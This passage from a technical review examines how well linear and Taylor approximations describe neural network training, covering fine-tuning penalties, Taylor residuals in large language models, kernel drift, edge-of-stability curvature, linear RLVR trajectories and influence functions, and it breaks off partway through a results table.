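2. At a distance d from the pretrained weights, the penalty pulls back at a speed of λd.
3. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most 2AE − λd, which gives d ≤ 2AE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ after a training time t.

With a penalty of strength λ, the distance stays below 2AE/λ, so a λ of at least 2AE/r keeps the weights within any chosen radius r. Without the penalty, the bound becomes 2AEt, which grows without limit as t increases.

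The second bound concerns the gap between the outputs of the penalized model and its linear copy. With B as a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes, the gap is at most

2A²E(4BE/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

This bound grows with training time whatever the penalty, and it becomes uninformative once t passes 1/λ + 1/A². Under these assumptions, neither model's training error can exceed E, so their outputs on the training set are never more than 2E apart, and after that time the bound exceeds 2E. The theorem thus limits how quickly the two models separate early in training, but it doesn't guarantee that they finish close together.

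The experiments depart from the theory in several ways. They use cross-entropy, a version of Adam, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices. They also apply the penalty selectively, only where moving back toward the pretrained weights would not raise the loss. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, at eight penalty strengths. Six of them are shown here:

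| λ | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
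| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The penalty clearly reduced how far the weights moved, but it had a much weaker effect on linearity. On SST-2, λ = 5 cut the distance by 85% but the output gap by only 6%, and weaker penalties widened the gap. If the gap came only from curvature that the linear copy ignores, moving about one-seventh as far should have cut it nearly fiftyfold. Accuracy dropped little until λ reached 50, where the output gaps were smallest but it fell by about 2 points on SST-2 and 5 on CoLA.

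Part of the gap may come from LoRA, which adds the product of two trainable matrices to a weight matrix. That product is nonlinear in its factors, just as the two-weight network is nonlinear in its weights. Standard LoRA also starts one factor at zero, so the initial derivative with respect to the other factor is zero. A copy that is linear in the two factors therefore misses every effect of training that other factor, even if the language model responds linearly to changes in its full weight matrices.

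The penalty imposes whatever linearity there is here, although the paper's title suggests a finding about fine-tuning in general. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always behave linearly and present the penalty as the remedy. In the SST-2 run without the penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model's predictions and the copy's was 0.54. For example, two-class predictions differ by that much when the real model gives one class a probability of 98% and the copy gives it 53%.

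The paper also uses the kernel's condition number to predict results before any fine-tuning, based on the linear theory. When the team trained the same two layers on four datasets, ranking the datasets by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by test loss. Four datasets of different difficulty are weak evidence, though, and the condition number did not help in choosing which weights to train on a given dataset. On Yelp reviews, four choices of weights had condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, but their accuracies were all between 88.20% and 88.24%.

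*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) nonetheless cites both papers as empirical support for linearizing pretrained language models, and uses the linearization to derive a better starting point for LoRA's two matrices. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B reached 56.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 50.6% with a standard variant of LoRA. A good starting point needs only gradients that are informative at the pretrained weights, so the method can succeed even if the model doesn't stay linear for the rest of training.

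### Taylor errors in models with billions of weights

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards. For larger models, the evidence is mainly Taylor residuals, the differences between the true output and the linear formula's output at the same weights.

*Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured residuals in 12 language models with 70 million to 8 billion weights. They first trained each model on all the tasks in a collection, took the result as the expansion point, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on random subsets of the same tasks. This setup favors linearity because the model has already been trained on every task in the subset. On average, fine-tuning moved the weights by no more than about 0.19% of the length of the whole weight vector.

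The error measure is the squared residual divided by the squared output. For Mistral-7B it was 0.00009 at a distance of 0.05%, 0.0004 at 0.20% and 0.004 at 0.25%. The tenfold rise between the last two distances is surprising, because if the leading neglected term dominated, the squared error would grow with the fourth power of the distance, or about 2.4 times. The error also rose sharply between these distances in most of the other models, but in Llama-3-8B it rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0005.

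These residuals were small enough for Li and colleagues' goal of choosing helpful training tasks without fine-tuning on every combination. Because the copy's gradients are frozen, fine-tuning it reduces to logistic regression, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor. They report that this method estimated the real fine-tuned losses with an error of about 1%.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, extend the measurements to 34 billion weights:

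| Model | SST-2 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

In the coin-flip task, the model reads who flipped a coin and who did not, and must work out which side is up. The errors are smaller in the two larger models, as the theory of wide networks would predict. But the paper does not report the distance between the expansion point and the weights where it evaluated the formula, so the errors may be smaller because the larger models' weights moved less.

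The weights may not even have changed. The accompanying text gives the expansion in terms of the weights, but elsewhere the paper uses SST-2 and coin flip to test in-context learning, in which the examples appear in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. For those tests, Zhang and colleagues expand the output around the numerical representation of a prompt. If the table comes from the same procedure, it describes how the models respond to different prompts and has no direct bearing on fine-tuning.

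It is also unclear whether the errors are squared, like those of Li and colleagues. If they are, 0.018 corresponds to an error of about 13% of the output, not 1.8%. The table is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning a model of this size is linear.

### A linear copy that forgets more slowly

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear copy and tracked what it learned over time. They used an artificial grammar, which let them check every rule separately. Each symbol expands into two, so after four levels a single starting symbol becomes a sequence of 16. At every level a symbol has several possible expansions, much as one idea can be worded in several ways.

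Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol. They then deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the rest. During fine-tuning, they measured how often the sequences it generated still used deleted rules. This share fell from about one half to almost zero at every level, first for the bottom rules, which link neighboring symbols, and last for the top rule, which links the two halves of the sequence.

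The linear copy had the same fine-tuning data and optimizer as the real model, but its Jacobian was frozen at the pretrained weights. Luo and colleagues ran it for 100,000 steps on grammars of three sizes, with four runs per size. The copy began to drop the deleted bottom-level rules at the same time as the real model, but it was slower at all the deeper levels.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to how the output depends on the rules. A linear readout of the model's existing features can represent a link between two neighboring symbols. Deeper rules involve nonlinear combinations of hidden symbols, and by the time the model adapts to them, adapting to the bottom rules has already changed the loss.

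In the real model, the time needed to suppress a rule at level ℓ grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of alternatives kept for each symbol. With three kept out of six, the top rule should take about five times as long as the bottom ones. Luo and colleagues derived this formula from a simplified model with fixed features, by calculating how strongly the first gradient step pushes against each kind of rule. Although the formula comes from a linear model, it fits the nonlinear network at every level and the linear copy mostly at the bottom one. They leave the reason open.

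Stable internal representations did not guarantee linearity either. As the real model stopped using the deleted rules, it still represented a deleted expansion and a kept one with the same meaning almost identically. The two representations diverged only after far more fine-tuning. But this test compares two inputs at the same point in training, so its result can stay the same while the Jacobian changes.

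In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used a penalty to pull the weights toward their pretrained values, much as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did. The penalty preserved the representations in the long run, but it didn't change the early suppression, and the weights had moved as far by then as they did without the penalty. Penalties of this strength would therefore probably not have made the real model match its linear copy.

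### How a small average error can hide different learning

The synthetic-grammar model is tiny, and a much wider network may well be closer to linear, so the slow forgetting of deeper rules might not occur in a model with 7 billion weights. But small residuals in such models don't rule it out, because they don't measure forgetting.

One reason is that both groups that measured residuals in large models divide the error by the whole output, most of which was there before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 10 to 10.5 and the linear formula predicts 10.25. The error is 2.4% of the output, or about 0.0006 when squared, which is as small as the smallest figures for the 13- and 34-billion-weight models. But the formula has missed half of the change, so dividing by the change instead would give an error of 50%. Malladi and colleagues did something closer to this when they measured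 the share of the improvement that the formula recovered.

Averaging can also hide errors concentrated in a few predictions. In the artificial grammar, a sequence of 16 symbols involves 15 next-symbol predictions, and only the one that opens the second half crosses the link that the top rule governs. If the linear copy had a squared relative error of 10% on that prediction and none on the others, its average would be below 0.7%. In ordinary text, too, most words are easy to predict from their neighbors, and the ones that depend on distant context have little effect on an average.

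A residual at the real model's weights doesn't measure how long a copy would take to learn the same thing. Suppose the two-weight network starts with both weights at 0.1 and has to learn an output of 1. When both weights have reached 0.11, the linear formula is still within 1% of the true output. But the real network's gradients grow as its weights grow, while the copy's gradients stay at their small starting values. If the loss is half the squared error, the real network takes about 2.3 units of training time to reach an output of 0.5, and the copy takes about 34. The deeper rules of the grammar also start with a weaker gradient than the bottom ones, so the same effect may explain some of the copy's delay.

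## How gradients and curvature change during training

A linear copy falls behind when the real network's gradients grow or change direction during training. Researchers can look for such changes without training a copy by saving the weights at many points in a run and computing the NTK or the Hessian at each one. A stable NTK supports a linear approximation made early in the run, and a stable Hessian supports a quadratic one.

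### Kernel distance and kernel velocity

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, introduced two measures of how the NTK drifts. Let K and K′ be the tables of kernel values on the same examples at two points in training. The kernel distance between them is

S = 1 − tr(KK′ᵀ) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. The kernel velocity is the distance between two nearby points divided by the training time between them. Fort and colleagues used a gap of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

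Kernel distance ignores overall scale. When the two-weight network learned an output of 2, its kernel doubled from 2 to 4, but the kernel distance is zero because the table for one input has a single entry. A small kernel distance therefore shows that the pattern of similarities between examples is stable, but the gradients may still have grown.

In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the kernel velocity was high at first, fell sharply within two or three epochs and then held steady at a low value above zero. Fort and colleagues saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown did not require the drop in learning rate that is usual during training.

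They also trained the real network up to a chosen epoch, froze its Jacobian and continued training with the linear copy. A copy frozen after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error of a copy frozen at the start. Copies frozen after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched full training. In another comparison, the real network continued with very small steps, and it beat the linear copy only if the switch came in the first few epochs. Large steps therefore don't explain the early nonlinearity, but they may explain why ordinary training kept its advantage over the copy for longer.

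### The cone effect

A kernel that changes at a steady velocity may stay within a small region rather than keep moving away from where it was. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this confinement, which they call the cone effect. They trained standard image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured how far the kernel moved from its position at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The distance from each position first rose and then levelled off.

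The kernel's remaining movement still affected test accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues switched to linearized training at different points in a run of 10,000 iterations, later switches generally gave better test accuracy, even after iteration 2,000. Fort and colleagues had already reported that the kernel kept moving and its performance kept improving, so Zhou and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast when they describe that earlier work as treating the later kernel as approximately fixed. Their new finding is that the later movement is confined, though they also show a counterexample in which the kernel keeps evolving with no clear second phase.

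*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports a kernel that settled more completely. In an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer, the kernel's difference from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply within 50 epochs and stayed near zero. But the measurement covered only 10 training examples, and a difference that looks negligible next to the large early changes could still affect predictions.

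The results of all three studies support expanding around partly or fully trained weights rather than random ones. This is encouraging for influence functions and fine-tuning methods, which start from trained models. But none of the studies included a large language model, and a kernel that is stable late in one run may not stay stable when fine-tuning introduces a new task.

### The curvature limit for gradient descent

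Curvature changes more regularly than the kernel, and the size of the training steps largely determines where it ends up. The loss L(x) = ½Sx² has one weight x and a fixed curvature S. Its gradient is Sx, so a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The same kind of step-size limit applies to linear models.

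With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 15, each step multiplies the value by −0.5, so a starting value of 1 becomes −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. If the curvature is 21, each step multiplies the value by −1.1, so it grows to about 2.6 after 10 steps and 117 after 50. For a quadratic loss with many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether training diverges.

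In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-workers reported that successful training usually reaches this limit. Under gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness of many networks rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but falls over longer periods. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability.

In a typical case from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness reached this limit around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the local quadratic predicts, and the loss started to rise. But the sharpness then fell below 200, the oscillations shrank, and the cycle began again.

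The quadratic approximation therefore correctly predicts the start of the oscillation but not its outcome, because the oscillation itself changes the curvature. Halving the step size doubles the limit, so methods that use the Hessian of a finished model may find curvature that partly reflects how the model was trained.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The missing effect comes from the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, as Alex Damian and co-workers showed in 2023. Let w̄ be the midpoint of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction (a vector of length 1) and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

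∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness at the midpoint and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the weights.

1. The first term is the ordinary gradient at the midpoint, which moves the weights toward lower loss.
2. The second term changes sign with x. It makes the weights bounce from side to side, and its effect on the midpoint averages out.
3. The third term contains x², so it keeps the same sign on both sides. A gradient step at the displaced point therefore includes a step of size ½ηx² toward lower sharpness.

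Larger oscillations reduce the sharpness faster, which eventually brings it back below the limit.

The two-weight network shows the same feedback. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the target is 1, the step size is 0.5 and the weights start at 2 and 0.55. The initial output is 1.1, so the error is 0.1. The curvature limit is 4, but the minimum that infinitely small steps would reach has a curvature of about 4.2. If the curvature stayed at 4.2, each step would multiply the error by about −1.1, and the error would reach nearly 5 after 40 steps. In the real network, the error grows to about 0.2 after 11 steps, then shrinks to about 0.01 by step 40.

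Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. Because r is squared, overshooting and undershooting both bring the weights closer to equal size. Minima are flatter when the weights are closer in size, and the network settles at a minimum with a curvature of about 3.8. A quadratic loss has no such feedback because its curvature is the same everywhere.

### Central flows and Edge Flow

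Predicting every bounce is hard, especially when several eigenvalues reach the limit at once. Cohen and colleagues instead predict the smoothed path through the middle of the oscillations, which they call the central flow. With one eigenvalue at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at exactly 2/η:

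σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote an inner product. At this value, the oscillation lowers the sharpness as fast as ordinary descent raises it. The equation has no adjustable constants, so Cohen and colleagues could test it directly. In the vision transformer, the formula predicted the measured variance of the oscillations. The central flow stayed close to the real weights, but the path of infinitely small gradient steps drifted steadily away from them once the network reached the limit. Central flows also predicted smoothed loss curves for several other architectures and for RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts each weight's step size.

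This is strong evidence that a third-order description captures behavior that the quadratic approximation misses. But the derivation is informal and assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness stays at the limit. It also does not explain progressive sharpening and covers only training on the full dataset at every step.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, removes the built-in constraint. His model has three coupled equations, for the midpoint of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the direction turns toward the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The size follows

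dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows exponentially above the limit and shrinks below it. The sharpness then regulates itself, because a larger oscillation changes the average gradient and pushes the midpoint toward flatter regions. Edge Flow follows gradient descent at least as closely as the earlier models in Marion's experiments. It also reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses the limit, which the central flow smooths away. Simulating it costs at least three times as much as gradient descent, and Marion leaves open exactly when the derivation is valid.

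Regis and Chewi (2026) relate the two models in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* by separating three time scales: the fast bouncing, the slower regulation of its size, and the still slower drift of the midpoint. The central flow averages over the first two. Rod flow, their earlier model, averages over only the bouncing, so it keeps the fluctuations at the onset. Regis and Chewi derive both models from a single function of two successive weight settings, which Litman introduced in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), and extend both to momentum and Adam.

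### Where the simple limit breaks down

The value 2/η is less universal than these models suggest. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with more than a dozen optimizers and divided the observed sharpness by the predicted limit, corrected for momentum and adaptive step sizes. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07, with the highest value from AdaGrad, which shrinks each weight's step as its past gradients accumulate. Even for plain gradient descent, the median ratio rose with the learning rate from 0.90 to 1.62.

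Lee and Lee attribute the gap to the direction of the updates. The usual limit assumes that updates keep pointing along the sharpest direction, but an optimizer may move mostly along flatter ones. They propose a different ratio, the fraction of the loss reduction predicted by the gradient for the actual update that curvature cancels. The median of this ratio stays below or near 1 for every optimizer. The ratio is below 1 exactly when a step lowers the loss, so a median below 1 means only that most steps reduced the loss. Still, the measurements show that the largest eigenvalue alone doesn't determine how an optimizer behaves.

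Language models usually train on small random batches and with variants of Adam, and both complicate the analysis. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the sharpness of the full loss can be misleading in batch training, and instead tracks curvature along the direction of each batch's update. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) finds more progressive sharpening with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate lets it increase.

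Measuring the Hessian of a large model takes a lot of compute, so evidence at scale is recent. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) estimates curvature from fewer than 10 forward passes and reports the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a model with 7 billion weights. A quadratic approximation made early in such a model's training would probably underestimate the later curvature.

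### Almost straight paths in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers use it to improve mathematical reasoning and programming. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that the model's weights and outputs change almost in proportion to the number of training steps.

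One study fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Across 12 runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. The study also tested whether outputs changed linearly. The original model wrote solutions to competition problems, and the study tracked the log-probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in those same texts as training went on. Straight lines fitted to these log-probabilities had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

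In an ordinary fine-tuning run, the median was only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning run also used a different starting model and dataset, and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

Wang and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the straight paths. The paths stayed about as straight with a tenfold higher learning rate, with plain gradient descent in place of Adam, and without any fine-tuning beforehand. The researchers conclude that noise is a key cause. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training discourages the correct steps in a failed solution along with the mistakes. Over many updates, these random errors should largely cancel, leaving a steady drift toward patterns common in successful answers.

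One experiment tested this explanation by adding noise to ordinary fine-tuning, randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell with more noise. This partly supports the explanation, but 0.58 is still below the R² of every reinforcement learning run. Reversing some signals also weakens the average signal, so the straighter paths may partly reflect slower learning.

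The theorem gives less support. It shows that the expected gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers before training. But the proof assumes lazy training, so it cannot show that the model trains lazily. The bound also becomes looser as the gradients of successful answers vary more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that noise causes the straightness.

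### Linear in time and linear in weights

A network can be linear in its weights without the weights changing linearly over time, and vice versa. Gradient descent on an exactly linear model usually moves the weights quickly at first and then more and more slowly as the training error shrinks. Their values plotted against time therefore form a curve, even though linearizing the model introduces no error.

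If both weights in the two-weight network rise from 1 to 2 at the same constant speed, their paths are straight, with an R² of 1. The output rises from 1 to 4 along a parabola, and a straight line fits it with an R² of 0.99. But the linear approximation at the starting weights underestimates that rise by a third. So an R² above 0.7 does not rule out large linearization errors. Even for a quantity proportional to the cube of time, a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.84.

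Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the network. When a layer's weights and its input both change steadily, their product contains a term that grows with the square of time. In the layer they examined, this term was small compared with the linear terms. This suggests nearly linear behavior along the path training took, but other directions could be much more curved.

### Extrapolating from early training

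If the weights move in a straight line during training, a few early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) should predict later ones. Wang and colleagues extended a line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900 and fell beyond that. Small errors in the line's estimated direction cause larger errors in the predicted weights the further the line is extended.

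Alternating between real training and extrapolation worked better because the real steps regularly correct the direction. With 20 real steps before every 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in standard training, which gives the paper's headline speedup of 6.1 times. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a more cautious schedule, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

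Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found a more regular path by first removing noise. For each weight matrix, they identified the single direction that accounts for most of its movement over the observed steps. Progress along that direction fitted a straight line with an R² above 0.98 in most matrices. They then extended the line to predict later weights and tested the resulting models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

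| Model | Before RLVR | Real training, step 500 | Steps observed | Extrapolated to 500 | To 750 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 75 | 85.6% | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

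Extrapolation to step 500 came close to real training in every row. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the number of steps observed, with no simple pattern. Observing more steps helped the 8-billion-weight model but hurt the 4-billion-weight one. In two rows, accuracy at step 1,000 fell below that of the model before any reinforcement learning.

Predicting with a curve instead of a line doesn't always improve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the first 75 steps of the smallest model, accuracy fell to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. A higher-order Taylor formula uses exact derivatives, but a cubic fitted to noisy checkpoints extrapolates the noise too. However, *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) finds that the dominant direction evolves nonlinearly when reinforcement learning uses LoRA, and trains a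 separate predictor to follow it. One reason for the difference may be that LoRA multiplies its trainable matrices together.

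## Retraining without one example

Extending a line through early checkpoints predicts the result of further training. Influence functions also extrapolate linearly, but they vary the weight of one training example in the loss. Leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without that example, checks their prediction directly.

### From the optimum to the inverse-Hessian formula

Let L be the average loss over N training examples and ℓ the loss on the example to remove. Bae and colleagues lower that example's weight by ε, so training minimizes L(θ) − εℓ(θ). Setting ε = 1/N removes the example from the loss. Let θ(ε) be the network weights that minimize this changed loss, so θ(0) is the original trained model.

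1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇L − ε∇ℓ = 0 at θ(ε).
2. This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is also zero: (∇²L − ε∇²ℓ)(dθ/dε) − ∇ℓ = 0.
3. At ε = 0 this becomes H(dθ/dε) = ∇ℓ, where H is the Hessian of L at the trained weights. The influence on the weights is therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ.
4. A straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/N predicts that removal changes the weights by (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ.
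5. By the chain rule, the predicted change in the loss on a test example is (1/N)∇ℓ_testᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

The derivation needs the loss to have a single minimum, because otherwise θ(ε) does not identify one model. Training must also have reached that minimum, or the equation in step 1 is false. The Hessian must be invertible, and 1/N must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two linear approximations in this derivation. Step 4 treats the trained weights as linear in ε, and step 5 treats the test loss as linear in the weights. Many published scores, including those in *Under the Influence* (2026), leave out the factor 1/N, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every example.

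The simplest case is a single number fitted to data by minimizing half the squared error, for which the best fit is the mean. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and we remove a 14. The mean of the other nine is 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient on the removed number is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula gives 5 − 9/10 = 4.1. This underestimates the change by a tenth because removing the number also lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.9, which the formula ignores. With 1,000 numbers, it would underestimate the change by a thousandth.

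Using the curvature of the remaining data gives exactly 4. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) states a similar result for models that predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. When the prediction uses the Hessian of the remaining data, the error in the predicted weights shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N.

For a neural network, the inverse Hessian takes the most computation. Since H is symmetric, software can compute H⁻¹∇ℓ_test once for each test example and then take its inner product with the gradient of every training example. Computing H⁻¹∇ℓ_test even once requires an iterative algorithm and usually damping.

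### Early successes and failures

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. Their test on a neural network used a small image classifier with 2,600 weights, and the predictions agreed well with retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi asked whether the predictions would also agree for other networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020).

The first experiments used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual effects put the training examples in the same order. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Agreement also fell considerably in networks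 eight layers deep, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose with depth.

In larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and compared predicted with actual effects for its 40 most influential training images:

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
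| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement was generally lower in the deeper networks. Weight decay did not always improve it, and on CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher agreement without it. In the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

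Basu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the Taylor approximation, because the predicted and actual weight changes differed most in the networks with poor correlations. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Without weight decay, the Iris network's Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and retraining had no unique minimum. Nonlinearity also doesn't easily explain the result for width, because theory predicts that wider networks are closer to linear. But wider networks have more flat directions, which may be the cause.

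The actual effects were also unreliable in the largest test, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, its loss on one of those images fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily mask the effect of removing a single photograph.

### Five parts of the mismatch

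Bae and colleagues separated these causes by going from retraining to the influence estimate in small steps. Let θₛ be the trained weights, whether or not training had converged. They compared six models:

1. A model trained from scratch without the example, from the original random weights.
2. A model that starts from θₛ and continues training without the example. Its difference from the first model is the warm-start gap.
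3. The same, with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖², which corresponds to damping. This adds the proximity gap.
4. The same, but with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs close to those at θₛ. This adds the non-convergence gap.
5. A linearized version of the fourth model, with a quadratic loss. This adds the linearization error.
6. The influence estimate, from an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. This adds the solver error.

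The warm-start gap can be large even in a model that is exactly linear. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. It fits example A when w₁ = 1 and example B when w₂ = 1, so training on both ends at (1, 1). If we train from scratch without B, w₂ never moves and the result is (1, 0). If we instead continue from (1, 1) without B, nothing changes, because the model already fits A. The influence formula also predicts no change, since the gradient on a perfectly fitted example is zero. It therefore matches continued training but misses the effect of training from scratch, even though there is no Taylor error.

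The non-convergence gap has a different source. Most networks stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so continued training changes them even if no example is missing. To remove this effect, Bae and colleagues defined the fourth model, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), as the weights that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above its tangent at the old output yₛ:

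Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

If the loss is half the squared error, this is ½‖y − yₛ‖², so the original targets drop out. The PBRF therefore describes a model that fits the removed example less well but keeps its weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. At ε = 0 the best weights are θₛ, even if ordinary training stopped early.

Linearizing the network and making the loss quadratic turns the first term into ½ΔᵀGΔ, where Δ = θ − θₛ and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives (G + λI)Δ = ε∇ℓ, so Δ = ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the damped influence formula that researchers use in practice. It therefore differs from the PBRF only because of linearization and solver error.

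### How large the five parts were

For each model and dataset, Bae and colleagues trained a base network and then repeated the procedure for 20 randomly chosen deletions, one example at a time. They measured each part as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. These are some of the results:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
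|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
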